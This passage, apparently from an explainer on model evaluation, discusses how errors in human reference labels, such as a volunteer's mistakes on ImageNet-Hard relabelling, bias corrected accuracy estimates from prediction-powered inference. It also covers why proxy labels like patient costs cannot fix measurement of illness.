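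### Errors in the reference sample

The volunteer also made mistakes, accepting four of the 14 wrong labels on test images with known answers. Correcting for this raises the volunteer's figure for the other half of ImageNet-Hard from 41% to 57%, with an interval from 40% to 90%. Guo could make this second correction only because two earlier relabellings agreed about the test images. Any mistake those relabellings share remains in the result.

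Every correction of this kind treats some set of labels as the truth, so it can't remove errors in those labels. If a model is right 70% of the time, but the people labelling the reference sample mark a tenth of its wrong answers as correct, they will mark about 73% of all its answers as correct. Estimates from prediction-powered inference will then centre on 73%, however good the judge is. With 200 labels, the margin of error is about five points, so the interval will usually still include 70%, but with 2,000 labels the margin is under two points and the interval will usually exclude it.

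The same applies to proxy labels. If a hospital corrects a model's predictions against a random sample of patients' costs, it will get a better estimate of cost but not of illness. To remove the error, the evaluator needs better reference labels, such as results from medical examinations of a sample of patients, or from running a model's code instead of asking people for their impressions of it.
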